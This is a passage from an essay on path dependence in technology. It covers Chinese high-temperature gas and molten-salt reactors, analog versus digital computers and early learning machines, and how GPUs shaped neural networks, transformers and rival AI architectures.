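World Nuclear News' *Construction of Chinese HTGR begins* (2026) reported in November that the first concrete had been poured for a 660-megawatt high-temperature gas-cooled reactor at Xuwei, China. It will stand beside two pressurised-water reactors of 1,208 megawatts each. The water reactors will make steam for a petrochemical complex, and the gas reactor will heat that steam further. China is reviving the neglected design for a job that needs its high temperatures, but light-water reactors will still supply most of the power.

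The second Chinese reactor, TMSR-LF1 in Gansu province, uses molten salt and produces 2 megawatts of heat. It first sustained a chain reaction in October 2023, and operators added thorium a year later. Thorium can't sustain a chain reaction by itself, but after absorbing a neutron it turns into uranium-233, which can. World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel* reports that the institute in charge announced on 1 November 2025 that the reactor had achieved this conversion.

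The evidence was data on protactinium-233, the step between thorium and uranium. China Daily's *China achieves 1st thorium-to-uranium fuel conversion in molten salt reactor* calls it "preliminary verification" that the thorium cycle is feasible. The reactor's conversion ratio is about 0.1, so it makes roughly one new atom of usable fuel for every ten it consumes. A reactor fed only thorium would need a ratio of at least 1.

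As of October 2026, the project was still at the testing stage. The institute plans to build a 10-megawatt research reactor next and a 100-megawatt demonstration reactor by about 2035. According to 蕃新聞, the most important obstacle is materials, because hot salt and radiation corrode the pipes and vessels. We can't yet infer much from this about the safety of a commercial plant.

### Paper reactors

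Rickover (1953) anticipated this problem in *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors*, an editorial for a reactor engineering journal. He describes "academic" reactors as simple, small, cheap, quick to build and not being built, and practical reactors as large, complicated, expensive and behind schedule. Practical reactors also need an immense amount of work on apparently trivial problems, and he singles out corrosion. Seventy-three years later, corrosion is the obstacle to using molten-salt reactors in power stations.

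Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* applies his warning to recent enthusiasm for molten salt, thorium and high-temperature gas reactors. Rickover was not neutral, since he was building light-water reactors when he wrote the warning. But his list fits the HTR-PM fairly well, and he would presumably have called his own answer about gas-cooled reactors academic.

Comparisons between light-water reactors and undeveloped alternatives are unfair to both. People judge light water by its accidents, but they judge an undeveloped reactor by its design, which includes only the faults its designers have thought of. However, light water has had decades of repairs and improvements that no rival received, so a rival's early breakdowns may be as poor a guide to its eventual safety as its early promises.

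More operating experience would help, but it takes a long time to collect. All pebble-bed reactors together have run for roughly 60 reactor-years, mostly in small test units. Suppose a design averaged one serious accident every 100 reactor-years. That rate would be intolerable, since a fleet of 400 reactors would have four such accidents a year. Yet the design would still have a 0.99^60, or about 55 percent, chance of running for 60 reactor-years without one. An accident-free record of that length therefore barely distinguishes a very safe reactor from a dangerous one, which is why deliberate tests like those at Shidao Bay matter so much.

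### Did the better reactor win?

There is a good case that light water won on merit. Light-water reactors get a lot of power from a small vessel, and engineers already knew how to handle water and steam. The HTR-PM's low power density lets it cool itself but also makes it expensive, because its core has a thirtieth of the power density of a light-water core and so needs thirty times the volume to produce the same heat. Newer light-water designs can also cool themselves, which was the rivals' main attraction. The American AP1000, for instance, can do so for three days without pumps or outside power.

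France may be the best evidence that light water won on cost. It had its own gas-graphite industry and strong political reasons to keep it, but it switched to light water in 1969 because the electricity looked cheaper. The reply is that American military spending and turnkey subsidies had helped make light water cheap by then. Both can be true. France chose sensibly among the reactors available in 1969, whose prices were partly a result of the American submarine program.

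This is third-degree path dependence, or remediable lock-in, only if someone also knew of a better reactor that was available at an acceptable cost. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, comes closest. He had helped to invent the light-water reactor, but he worried about its safety and promoted molten salt instead, and he lost his post in 1973. He may have been right, but his evidence was one small experiment. The modular gas reactor is a stronger candidate than molten salt. German engineers developed the concept behind the HTR-PM, but nobody in Germany built it, and its ability to cool itself was not proven at commercial scale until 2023.

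Even with that proof, a safer reactor may not be worth its higher cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a meltdown costs $200 billion, a light-water reactor has one every 4,000 years of operation, and a gas reactor never has one. Switching then saves an average of $50 million per reactor each year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 84 percent of the time produces about 7.4 million megawatt-hours a year, so the saving is about $7 per megawatt-hour. If light-water electricity costs $70 per megawatt-hour, the gas reactor's 20 percent premium is $14, twice the saving. With a meltdown every 2,000 years, the premium and the saving would be about equal.

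I'd therefore call this second-degree path dependence at most. The Navy's early choice probably shaped the industry for decades, and governments may have reason to regret not testing more alternatives. But the people who chose light water in the 1950s and 1960s couldn't have bought a reactor they knew to be safer, because nobody had one to sell.

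## Analog computers and the first thinking machines

Computing allows a fairer comparison than nuclear power, because engineers in the 1950s could buy two kinds of computer that both worked. Analog computers solved equations for aircraft and missile designers for decades, but by the mid-1970s digital machines had replaced nearly all of them. This competition is relevant to the claim about methods. Several people also tried to build thinking machines without digital computers, and their attempts help test the claim about aims.

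### How an analog computer solves an equation

Many engineering problems take the form of differential equations, which describe how fast a quantity changes. For example, the further a weight on a spring moves from its resting point, the harder the spring pulls it back, and an engineer wants to know where the weight will be at each moment. Calculating this requires integration, which means adding up many small changes.

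A mechanical integrator does this with a small wheel that stands on a flat, turning disc. At 4 centimetres from the disc's centre, the wheel turns twice as fast as at 2 centimetres. If the disc turns at a steady rate and the wheel's distance from the centre represents the weight's velocity, the wheel's total rotation represents how far the weight has moved.

The spring problem needs two integrators. The first turns acceleration into velocity, and the second turns velocity into position. Since the spring's pull depends on the weight's position, a shaft carries the position, with its direction reversed, back to the first integrator, where it sets the acceleration. The shafts then turn back and forth as the weight would, while a pen draws the curve.

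Lord Kelvin worked out in 1876 that connected integrators could solve such equations, but the integrators' wheels turned too weakly to drive one another, as Care explains in *A Chronology of Analogue Computing*. Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), solved this problem with a torque amplifier, which works like a ship's capstan and lets a small force control a larger one. He completed his differential analyzer around 1931.

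After the Second World War, engineers replaced the discs and wheels with electronic amplifiers and capacitors. A voltage represented each quantity, and plug-in cables connected the parts. According to Bissell (2004), in *A great disappearing act*, the first electronic integrators were less precise than the mechanical ones but smaller, cheaper and faster. A basic machine cost $8,000, as much as 20 hours on MIT's mechanical analyzer at $400 an hour (Vahrenkamp, 2019, *The Computing Boom in the US Aeronautical Industry, 1945–1965*).

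The US Navy used one of these machines in Project Cyclone, its programme for simulating guided missiles. The Computer History Museum counts more than 60 commercial versions in use by 1950. Simulating a missile flight took about a minute. Bissell, citing the historian James Small, reports that a digital computer needed 60 to 130 hours to check the result. An engineer at an analog machine could also turn a knob to change part of the design and see the new curve almost at once.

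### The price of another decimal place

People argued about analog and digital computing long before electronics. In 1885 Henry Babbage, whose father Charles had designed mechanical digital computers, predicted that reliable arithmetical machines would make all but the simplest integrators obsolete. The engineer Henry Hele Shaw replied that the two kinds of machine did different jobs. That remained true for more than fifty years, but digital machines eventually replaced integrators as Babbage had predicted.

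The main technical complaint about analog machines was that they were imprecise. John Mauchly, who later helped design the electronic digital computer ENIAC, wrote in 1941 that analog devices had limited accuracy, whereas machines that count had no theoretical limit. *A Multi-Stranded Chronology of Analogue Computing* (Care, 2010) describes ENIAC as essentially the digital replacement for the differential analyzer.

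In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, the mathematician John von Neumann writes that electrical analog machines are rarely more precise than 1 part in 1,000, and that mechanical ones reach 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 at best.

Suppose an analog machine uses voltages from 0 to 100 volts, with random errors of about 0.1 volt, or 1 part in 1,000. Another decimal place requires errors of only 0.01 volt. The operator could average repeated runs, but random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of runs, so making the answer ten times as precise takes 100 runs. Averaging also can't correct the error from a resistor that is always slightly too large, so the machine would need better parts as well.

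A digital machine gets another decimal place by storing one more digit. Going from three digits to four takes about a third more equipment. In von Neumann's own example, going from twelve digits to thirteen takes 1/12, or 8.3 percent, more equipment and reduces speed by about the same percentage.

| Precision | Analog runs to average | Digits in a digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
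| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 6 |

For some digital operations, the added work exceeds von Neumann's figure. To multiply two numbers by the method children learn at school, a machine multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other. This takes 144 single-digit multiplications for twelve-digit numbers and 169 for thirteen-digit numbers, an increase of 17 percent, which is still far less than a hundredfold increase.

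Noise also builds up as an analog signal moves through the machine. If it passes through 100 parts and each adds an independent random error of 0.1 percent, the total error will typically be about 1 percent. A digital circuit can remove small errors at every step. If 0 volts means zero and 5 volts means one, a circuit that receives 4.7 volts treats it as a one and sends out 5 volts.

According to The Shape of Code (2023), von Neumann pointed out in a 1948 lecture that digital machines could already perform 100 million operations without a mistake, while the signal in analog systems was often only 100 times as strong as the noise. Digital calculations accumulate rounding errors, but a programmer can reduce these by carrying more digits.

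Changing the problem was also easier on later digital machines. An analog computer needs more amplifiers for each additional equation, and Vahrenkamp reports that the largest installations took several months to set up and suffered from unreliable plug connections. A digital computer can reuse the same arithmetic unit, so a larger problem mainly requires more time. ENIAC's operators originally still had to rewire it by hand for each new problem. *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, by Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann, set out a design that kept the instructions in memory, so the operator could change the program without rewiring the machine.

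Exact copying probably mattered more as programs grew, because it let thousands of people use and improve the same program. Analog engineers could share a wiring diagram, but no two machines had resistors with exactly the same values.

### Did digital computers win on merit?

Precision may explain less than von Neumann's figures suggest. Vahrenkamp points out that aircraft designers had only rough data, so an error of 1 to 5 percent was usually acceptable. Engineers often rechecked analog results on digital machines and found no discrepancies. In his view, supporters of digital computing used accuracy to disparage their rivals, and von Neumann's own work on weather and nuclear weapons also relied on rough data.

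Small's *The Analogue Alternative* treats analog computing as a real alternative to digital computing until the 1970s and attributes its decline more to non-technical than to technical factors. One such factor was what engineers wanted from a computer. Care, drawing on the historian David Mindell, describes how Bush's group at MIT combined calculation with experiments on physical models. Many engineers liked analog computers because using them felt like working with the real system, which mattered little to mathematicians or accountants.

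Analog computing had powerful supporters. Small (1993), in *General-purpose electronic analog computing*, attributes its post-war growth mainly to demand from aircraft designers, especially those working on military aircraft and missiles. The American armed forces paid for both analog and digital computers, so it is hard to argue that they deprived either of money.

A better explanation is that digital computers could do more kinds of work. According to Vahrenkamp, analog computers were good at differential equations but could not keep bank accounts, manage a warehouse or find large prime numbers. Bissell notes that digital machines had a much larger market, particularly in business. That market helped to pay for faster and cheaper digital machines, which took over the jobs that analog machines had done better. This is a case of increasing returns, but the initial advantage was not an accident,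 because analog computers could not have run a payroll however many customers they had.

The decline was also slow. Manufacturers sold hybrid machines that combined both kinds of computing, and small desktop analog computers found new buyers in the 1960s and 1970s. One model's uses included satellite design and chemotherapy studies, according to the Computer History Museum's *Analog On Your Team*. Care attributes the decline partly to faster, cheaper digital hardware and partly to new mathematical methods. By the late 1970s it was clear that digital machines would soon overtake analog ones in speed too, and speed had been the best reason to keep an analog machine.

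Engineers who switched to digital computers could also keep using their skills, unlike typists who switched to Dvorak. In 1949 engineers at the aircraft maker Northrop invented MADDIDA, a digital computer that users set up like a differential analyzer. Later programmers wrote software that imitated analog computers, and engineers still connect on-screen integrators in the simulation program Simulink. Switching was therefore relatively easy, and nobody has shown that those who switched gave up something better. Some lock-in may have occurred later, once most research money went to digital machines, but the original choice doesn't look like remediable lock-in.

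The computer designer Daniel Hillis thinks engineers have taken digital computing too far and that analog hardware might do some jobs better. But in his reply to Dyson (2019) in *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, he calls this an engineering question and doubts that it fundamentally changes what AI can do.

### Thinking machines without digital computers

The following machines all played a game, adapted or learned without a digital computer.

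| Machine | Date | What it did | How it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo Torres Quevedo's chess automaton | 1912 | Played king and rook against a person's lone king | Electrical switches and fixed rules |
| Ross Ashby's homeostat | 1948 | Regained its balance after a disturbance | Magnets, currents and stepping switches |
| Grey Walter's tortoises | 1948–49 | Steered towards light, around obstacles and back to a charger | A light sensor, a touch sensor, two motors and two vacuum tubes |
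| Marvin Minsky's SNARC | 1951 | Learned routes through a simulated maze | Vacuum tubes and 40 knobs that the machine turned itself |
| Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron | 1960 | Learned to sort simple images | Light sensors and variable resistors turned by motors |

The chess automaton is the hardest of these to explain under the claim about aims, because Torres Quevedo, a Spanish engineer, built it about three decades before the first electronic digital computers. It followed a short list of rules. For example, if the opponent's king came too near the rook, the rook moved to the far side of the board. The machine could always force checkmate, though not always in the fewest moves, and it signalled when its opponent made an illegal move.

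Its switches, however, dealt with separate squares and moves, as a digital circuit would, so it was not an analog machine. It is therefore evidence that someone could want a game-playing machine before programmable computers existed, but not that an analog paradigm would have led people to build one.

Ashby's homeostat is better evidence on that point. Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to explain how a brain adapts and had published the basic principle in 1940. The homeostat had four boxes, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each magnet's position controlled an electric current, which flowed through coils in all four boxes and pushed on their magnets. With some settings, the pushes brought every magnet back to the centre, but with others, a small movement grew until a magnet reached the end of its range.

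When a magnet strayed too far, a switch in its box stepped to the next of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random. If the magnets still didn't settle, the switch stepped again. The four boxes together had 390,625 combinations of settings. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two magnets together, and the switches would keep stepping until the magnets settled under the new conditions.

The homeostat adapted in a limited sense, because it searched for a combination without being set to it in advance. But it searched blindly and stored nothing about earlier solutions, and ten boxes of the same kind would have had about 95 trillion combinations. Despite these limits, *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs* quotes Ashby's 1952 book as aiming at "a specification for building an artificial brain". That sounds a lot like AI, even if Ashby pictured the brain differently from the later founders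 of the field.

The Mark I Perceptron searched less blindly because it used its mistakes to guide the search. Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, gave it a grid of 400 light sensors connected to 512 *association units*. Each unit switched on when it received enough signal from its own group of sensors. Another set of units produced the machine's answer by adding up the signals from the active association units, each multiplied by a weight. Each weight was set by a variable resistor, which an electric motor could adjust by turning a shaft.

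Suppose the machine should answer "square" when the total is positive and "circle" when it is negative. Someone shows it a circle, which switches on three association units with weights of 2, −1 and 1. The total is 2, so the machine wrongly answers "square". The motors reduce each of these weights by 1, giving 1, −2 and 0, and leave the weights of inactive units unchanged. The total for the same picture is now −1, so the machine answers "circle". After enough corrections, the machine could also sort some pictures outside its training set.

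Rosenblatt's machine stored what it learned in the positions of its shafts, so its learning was analog. But he had first simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704, a digital computer, so we can't infer from his project what he would have done in a society without digital machines. The same problem affects Walter's tortoises and Minsky's SNARC to a lesser degree, since both men worked when digital computers were already in the news.

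### Neurons in the design of the digital computer

Ideas about brains also influenced computers. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a simplified model of a nerve cell. Their neuron is either on or off, and it switches on when enough of its inputs are on. A neuron with two inputs computes "A and B" if it needs both to be on, and "A or B" if it needs only one. They also allowed inputs that stop a neuron from switching on, which let it compute "not". Networks of these neurons can therefore carry out logical operations.

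Von Neumann (1945) used this model in his report on EDVAC, a planned successor to ENIAC that would keep its program in memory. He described the computer's basic elements as simplified neurons and noted that vacuum tubes could imitate them. He also compared the machine's input and output to the sensory and motor nerves. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) still placed the theory of automata on the border of computing, logic and the study of nerve networks.

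McCulloch and Pitts described thinking as logic before ENIAC ran, though they knew Turing's mathematical work on computation. The idea of the brain as a digital computer therefore did not simply follow from building digital computers. The neuron model did not make computers digital either, since ENIAC's designers had already chosen digital electronics for other reasons, and EDVAC would probably have been digital without McCulloch and Pitts.

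Once digital computers existed, they strengthened the comparison between brains and machines. *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs* notes that by 1950 Norbert Wiener felt the need to warn against seeing the brain "as a glorified digital machine". Ideas about the brain and ideas about computing influenced each other, so the computing paradigm can't be the only source of the ambition to build artificial minds.

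### What changed after Dartmouth

Digital computers did make a new kind of AI practical. At the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program they had developed with Cliff Shaw to prove theorems in logic. It stored each formula as a list of symbols. It worked backwards from the theorem, searching for simpler statements that would imply it, until it reached an axiom or an earlier theorem. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, an attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

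This approach, now called symbolic AI, suits a programmable digital computer. The Logic Theorist had to create and discard formulas as it went, and nobody could know in advance how many it would need. An analog computer has a fixed number of parts, which somebody has to connect before the calculation starts. People could in principle do the same work by hand, and early in 1956 Simon tested the program by having family members and students act out its parts with cards. But a society that relied on analog computers would have had little reason to develop symbolic AI on a large scale.

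Minsky built a learning machine from knobs and vacuum tubes in 1951, helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop five years later, and then became a leader of symbolic AI. His aim of building a thinking machine came first, and his methods changed as digital computers became available. A single career is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that a computing paradigm shapes researchers' methods much better than the claim that it shapes their aims.

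Even the turn to symbolic AI had causes other than digital computing. John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to separate the new field from cybernetics and, reportedly, to keep Wiener out of it. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* reports that Mary Catherine Bateson, whose parents took part in the early cybernetics conferences, thought people had neglected cybernetics' study of whole systems because they preferred "marketable gadgets". Neural networks later returned on digital hardware, so digital computing can't have required symbolic AI either.

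These machines also give little support to the claim about safety. A programmer could read the Logic Theorist's rules and follow the steps of a proof, but could not tell from any of the Mark I Perceptron's hundreds of shaft positions why it had classified a picture as a square. If digital computing delayed learning machines in favour of symbolic programs, it may for a while have promoted the kind of AI that people could inspect more easily. A society with only analog computers might have put more effort into machines that were harder to inspect.

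The machines built by Torres Quevedo and Ashby refute the strict version of the claim about aims if building one machine that plays chess or adapts counts as pursuing AI, but not if pursuing AI means running a large research programme. Neither machine led to a field as large as the one that grew up after Dartmouth. Digital computers may have turned an old ambition into a field by letting researchers share programs and try new ideas without building a new machine each time. We can't tell whether analog machines would eventually have done the same, because by the time people were building several analog ones, digital computers were already spreading.

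## Neural networks and graphics chips

Rosenblatt's perceptron machine could learn to sort images in 1960, but neural networks did not take over AI until the 2010s. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes much of the delay to computers. A research idea wins the hardware lottery, in her sense, when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. On her account, neural networks lost this lottery for decades, then won when researchers began training them on chips designed for video games. This is the strongest case for the claim about methods because it concerns the kind of AI that nearly everyone now uses.

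### Decades on the wrong machines

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted signals, as Rosenblatt's machine did, and passes the result to the next layer. His machine adjusted only one layer of weights. A network with several layers can learn more, but the early layers affect the answer only indirectly, so it is harder to know how to change their weights. Backpropagation solves this problem. The program compares the network's answer with the correct one, works backwards from the last layer to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

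Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963 and says it was reinvented in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with a layered network for recognising images. Most of the algorithms were therefore ready more than twenty years before the field widely accepted *deep* networks, which have many layers.

Hooker's explanation starts with the number of multiplications a network needs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so one pass through it takes a million multiplications. None depends on the result of another, so a million small processors could do them all at once. An ordinary processor does only a few at a time, and it has to fetch its data from memory through a single channel, which engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck. She argues that training a network soon used up the channel's capacity.

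In essays from the early 1980s, researchers already argued, partly from evidence about the brain, that neural networks would need many processors working in parallel. Several groups built chips for neural networks around 1990, but each new version needed custom silicon, and there were no consumer sales to help pay for it.

Ordinary processors were also improving too fast for specialised ones to compete. Suppose a specialised chip is eight times as fast as today's ordinary processor and takes two years to develop. If ordinary processors double in speed every two years, the specialised chip is only four times as fast when it goes on sale, and ordinary processors catch up four years after that.

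Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, which handle logical expressions well. Neural network researchers usually had to write their programs in lower-level languages. Torch, one of the first widely useful software libraries for neural networks, appeared in 2002.

### Chips made for games

A video game has to work out the colour of about a million pixels many times a second, and it can calculate most of them independently. Graphics chips, or GPUs, therefore contain many small processors that do similar calculations at the same time. Neural networks need the same kind of chip, though GPUs weren't originally designed for them.

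Early graphics chips could only carry out a fixed series of drawing steps. According to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026), makers first let programmers control how the chips coloured pixels, then how they handled shapes, and in 2007 the CUDA system let programmers run any parallel calculation. Each change came when designers could no longer foresee everything people would want from fixed hardware. Hooker is right to call the fit with neural networks a fluke, but chips that could do more than graphics were probably coming anyway.

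Hooker compares two papers to show how much difference graphics chips made. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that classified cats. A year later, by her account, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Counting cores exaggerates the gap, because a graphics chip of that time could contain more than a thousand small processors. Even so, a university lab could afford four graphics chips, whereas few organisations had 16,000 processor cores to spare.

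The comparison also counts against Hooker's claim that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with many layers on ordinary processors, since Google did so in 2012. But using these processors made training so expensive that it was practically impossible for most researchers.

Neural networks were similarly slow to catch on in machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och showed that a statistical translation system kept improving as he gave it more text, up to more than a trillion words. Such systems relied on large tables of phrases. In 2006 another group added a neural network to one, but the idea gained little support for almost a decade. Opinion changed quickly once researchers could train larger networks on graphics chips. By 2016 neural systems had swept the field's annual competitions, and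 Google Translate had switched to one.

### Why transformers suit parallel chips

The transformer, a network design from 2017, is the basis of most large language models. It largely replaced the recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A recurrent network needs its summary from the ninth word to update it at the tenth, and the summary from the eighth to update it at the ninth. A text of n words therefore takes n consecutive steps, however many processors the chip has.

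A transformer layer compares each word with the words before it, an operation called attention, instead of keeping a running summary. It then updates its representation of every word. During training the whole text is available from the start, so the chip can make all the comparisons at once and then all the updates at once, taking two steps for a text of any length.

Suppose both designs represent a word by 1,000 numbers. Updating a word then takes 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, multiplications, and comparing two words takes 1,000. A text of n words has n(n + 1)/2 pairs to compare, including each word with itself. In simplified form, one layer needs:

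| Words in the text | Steps in a row, recurrent | Steps in a row, transformer | Multiplications, recurrent | Multiplications, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 0.1 billion | 0.105 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 10 billion | 60 billion |

On a machine that did one multiplication at a time, the transformer would take 50 percent longer than the recurrent network for 1,000 words and six times as long for 10,000. With enough processors to do each step in one go, the transformer would finish in two steps, while the recurrent network would still be on its second word. No real chip has that many processors, but the transformer can use thousands at once. Which design is faster depends on the machine, as expected from Hooker's argument.

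*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that current designs, such as the transformer, give up some ability to reason in sequence so that they can train in parallel. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and someone swaps the cups fifty times. A recurrent network can update the ball's position after each swap. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can work through only a limited number of dependent steps. It can write down the ball's position after each swap and read it back, but then it must again work one step at a time.

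### Ideas that don't fit the chips

Hooker expects hardware lotteries to matter more in the future. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, and it makes economic sense only if people will use it for the same purpose for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that are already commercially successful.

Her main recent example is the capsule network, a design for recognising images. Ordinary image networks are good at detecting parts, such as eyes and a mouth, but poor at tracking how the parts fit together. In a capsule network, a group of units represents both a part and its position. The "eye" group and the "mouth" group each predict where the face should be, and the network recognises a face if the predictions agree.

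In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics chips and other accelerators. Programmers had tuned the software for those chips to a few standard operations, and capsule networks needed different ones. The best workaround was to rearrange the data to fit the standard operations, which meant copying about a hundred times more data than necessary.

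Some of this trouble came from the software, not the chips. In *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, Nair and Jiang (2018) made training 2.2 times as fast by using a tool that automatically writes code for new operations. Barham and Isard also found that the tool could beat hand-written code for one operation, but it took about 17 minutes to do so, and a complete network contains many operations. In their abstract, they complain more broadly that engineers keep improving performance on five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas gradually harder to explore.

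Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have become better than ordinary neural networks with more work, and Hooker doesn't claim that they would. The example shows that an unusual idea is harder to test, which is enough to discourage people, but it doesn't show that the field missed anything valuable.

Hardware makers do sometimes adapt. Researchers can delete many of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy, but early accelerators could not take advantage of the scattered gaps. By 2020, companies were selling the first chips with some support for such gaps. Chipmakers probably adapted partly because deleting weights reduces the computation that ordinary neural networks need, so the feature already had customers.

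### Has AI research narrowed?

If the field is locking in to one method, published research should become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on a public collection of 1.84 million scientific papers, which ran to August 2020 and included roughly 100,000 about AI. They used a program to sort the words in the papers' abstracts into topics, then calculated three measures of topic diversity.

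The *balance* measure depends on how evenly papers are spread over the topics. The *Weitzman* measure depends on how different the topics are, regardless of how many papers each has. The *Rao-Stirling* measure combines the two by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them. If two topics each have half of the papers and the distance between them is 0.8, their score is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If one topic grows to 90 percent of the papers, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072, but the Weitzman measure stays the same.

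Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly grew earlier and then levelled off. The range of AI research therefore seems to have stopped widening rather than narrowed, although some checks with other methods found a decline. The stagnation is surprising because 60 percent of the AI papers appeared after 2018, and so much new work might have been expected to cover a wider range of topics.

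Companies did narrower research than everyone else. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and the company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, language, images and the hardware to support them, and did less work on symbolic methods, health and ethics.

A second test, which compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each one published, gave weaker results. Going by the reported t-values, only 5 of its 18 estimates show a clear difference between companies and other organisations. Some of the narrowest research came from famous universities, including MIT and Stanford, so company ownership can't be the whole explanation.

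In an essay for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger concede that they cannot say whether companies caused the change, and that concentrating on one method might be efficient if it keeps people from wasting time on dead ends. The same difficulty arises with light-water reactors, where a leading design attracts more work both because it is good and because it is already ahead.

Those data end before the boom in language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, but 3,720 did in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from less than 4 percent to about 19 percent between 2022 and 2025. Papers without that keyword also nearly doubled over those three years, from about 8,400 to 16,100. The counts give little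 information about how varied the language-model papers are.

### DeepMind's reasons for expecting more of the same

Shah and colleagues base their safety plans on the assumption that the present paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future. They define it broadly as machines that learn and search, using growing amounts of data and computing power and algorithms that make more efficient use of both.

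Neural networks trained on graphics chips have reliably improved with more computing power and data. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and some researchers consider it plausible that this growth can continue until 2030.

The second is that a new paradigm would start far behind. They describe a "first mover advantage" in expertise and capital. Companies have bought chips and built data centres for the present methods, and a different method might not use them as well. Universities and employers have trained a large workforce in the present methods, which is best placed to improve what it already knows. As long as progress continues, an untried alternative also looks riskier and slower to pay off, and switching could leave expensive equipment idle. Finally, they know of no alternative that comes close to the present paradigm.

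The advantage in skills and equipment is a clear case of increasing returns. It would protect an inferior paradigm as well as a superior one, much as trained typists protected QWERTY, so it suggests that the present methods will last, but not that they are the best. The record of results is better evidence of merit, though it can't show what an alternative would have achieved with the same money.

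Shah and colleagues themselves raise the objection that rising costs make cheaper alternatives more attractive. They cite an estimate that the cost of training leading systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $8 billion in five years. Even halving that cost would justify a great deal of research. Shah and colleagues still expect most investment to stay with the present paradigm.

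They also say that many of their safety plans would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over. People who switched to a supposedly safer kind of AI would therefore lose some of what they had learned about controlling the old kind, and the new kind would have to be enough safer to make up for that loss.

### How the rivals are doing

*State-space models* bring back the recurrent network's running summary in a form that parallel chips can handle. They do this by keeping each update simple. Suppose the summary is a single number s, and each word multiplies it by a number a and then adds a number b. After two words, the summary is:

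a₂(a₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)s + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

Two updates in a row still multiply s by one number and add another, so the chip can merge them into one before it has the value of s. It can then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand updates take about ten rounds, because ten doublings make 1,024.

These models are weaker at memory because they fit the whole text into a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every word. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained models of both kinds with eight billion weights each. The pure state-space model did about as well as the transformer on many tests but worse when it had to copy details exactly, such as a number from a phone book. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 standard tests. Nvidia and IBM both released hybrid models in 2025.

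*Diffusion language models* address a different weakness of transformers, which train on a whole text at once but normally write one word at a time. A diffusion model starts with blanks or random words and fills in or corrects many of them in each round. By Google's own figures, its experimental Gemini Diffusion of May 2025 was very fast and roughly matched one of the company's small conventional models at programming, but scored 40.4 percent on difficult science questions against the other model's 56.5.

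Both rivals run on graphics chips and learn by backpropagation, and diffusion models usually contain a transformer. They would still belong to the present paradigm, as Shah and colleagues define it, even if they completely replaced ordinary transformers. Researchers have, in effect, redesigned older ideas to suit the chips, which supports Hooker's view that hardware shapes methods.

Researchers have achieved less with more unusual chips. Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, which send signals only some of the time. In preliminary results from 2025, a language model with 370 million weights ran on Intel's Loihi 2 chip up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small graphics chip and used half the energy, but the model was tiny by current standards.

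Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise to draw samples from a probability distribution. Extropic, which develops these chips, estimated in 2025 that its design could generate simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics chip uses. The estimate relied on simulating a chip the company had not yet built at the necessary size.

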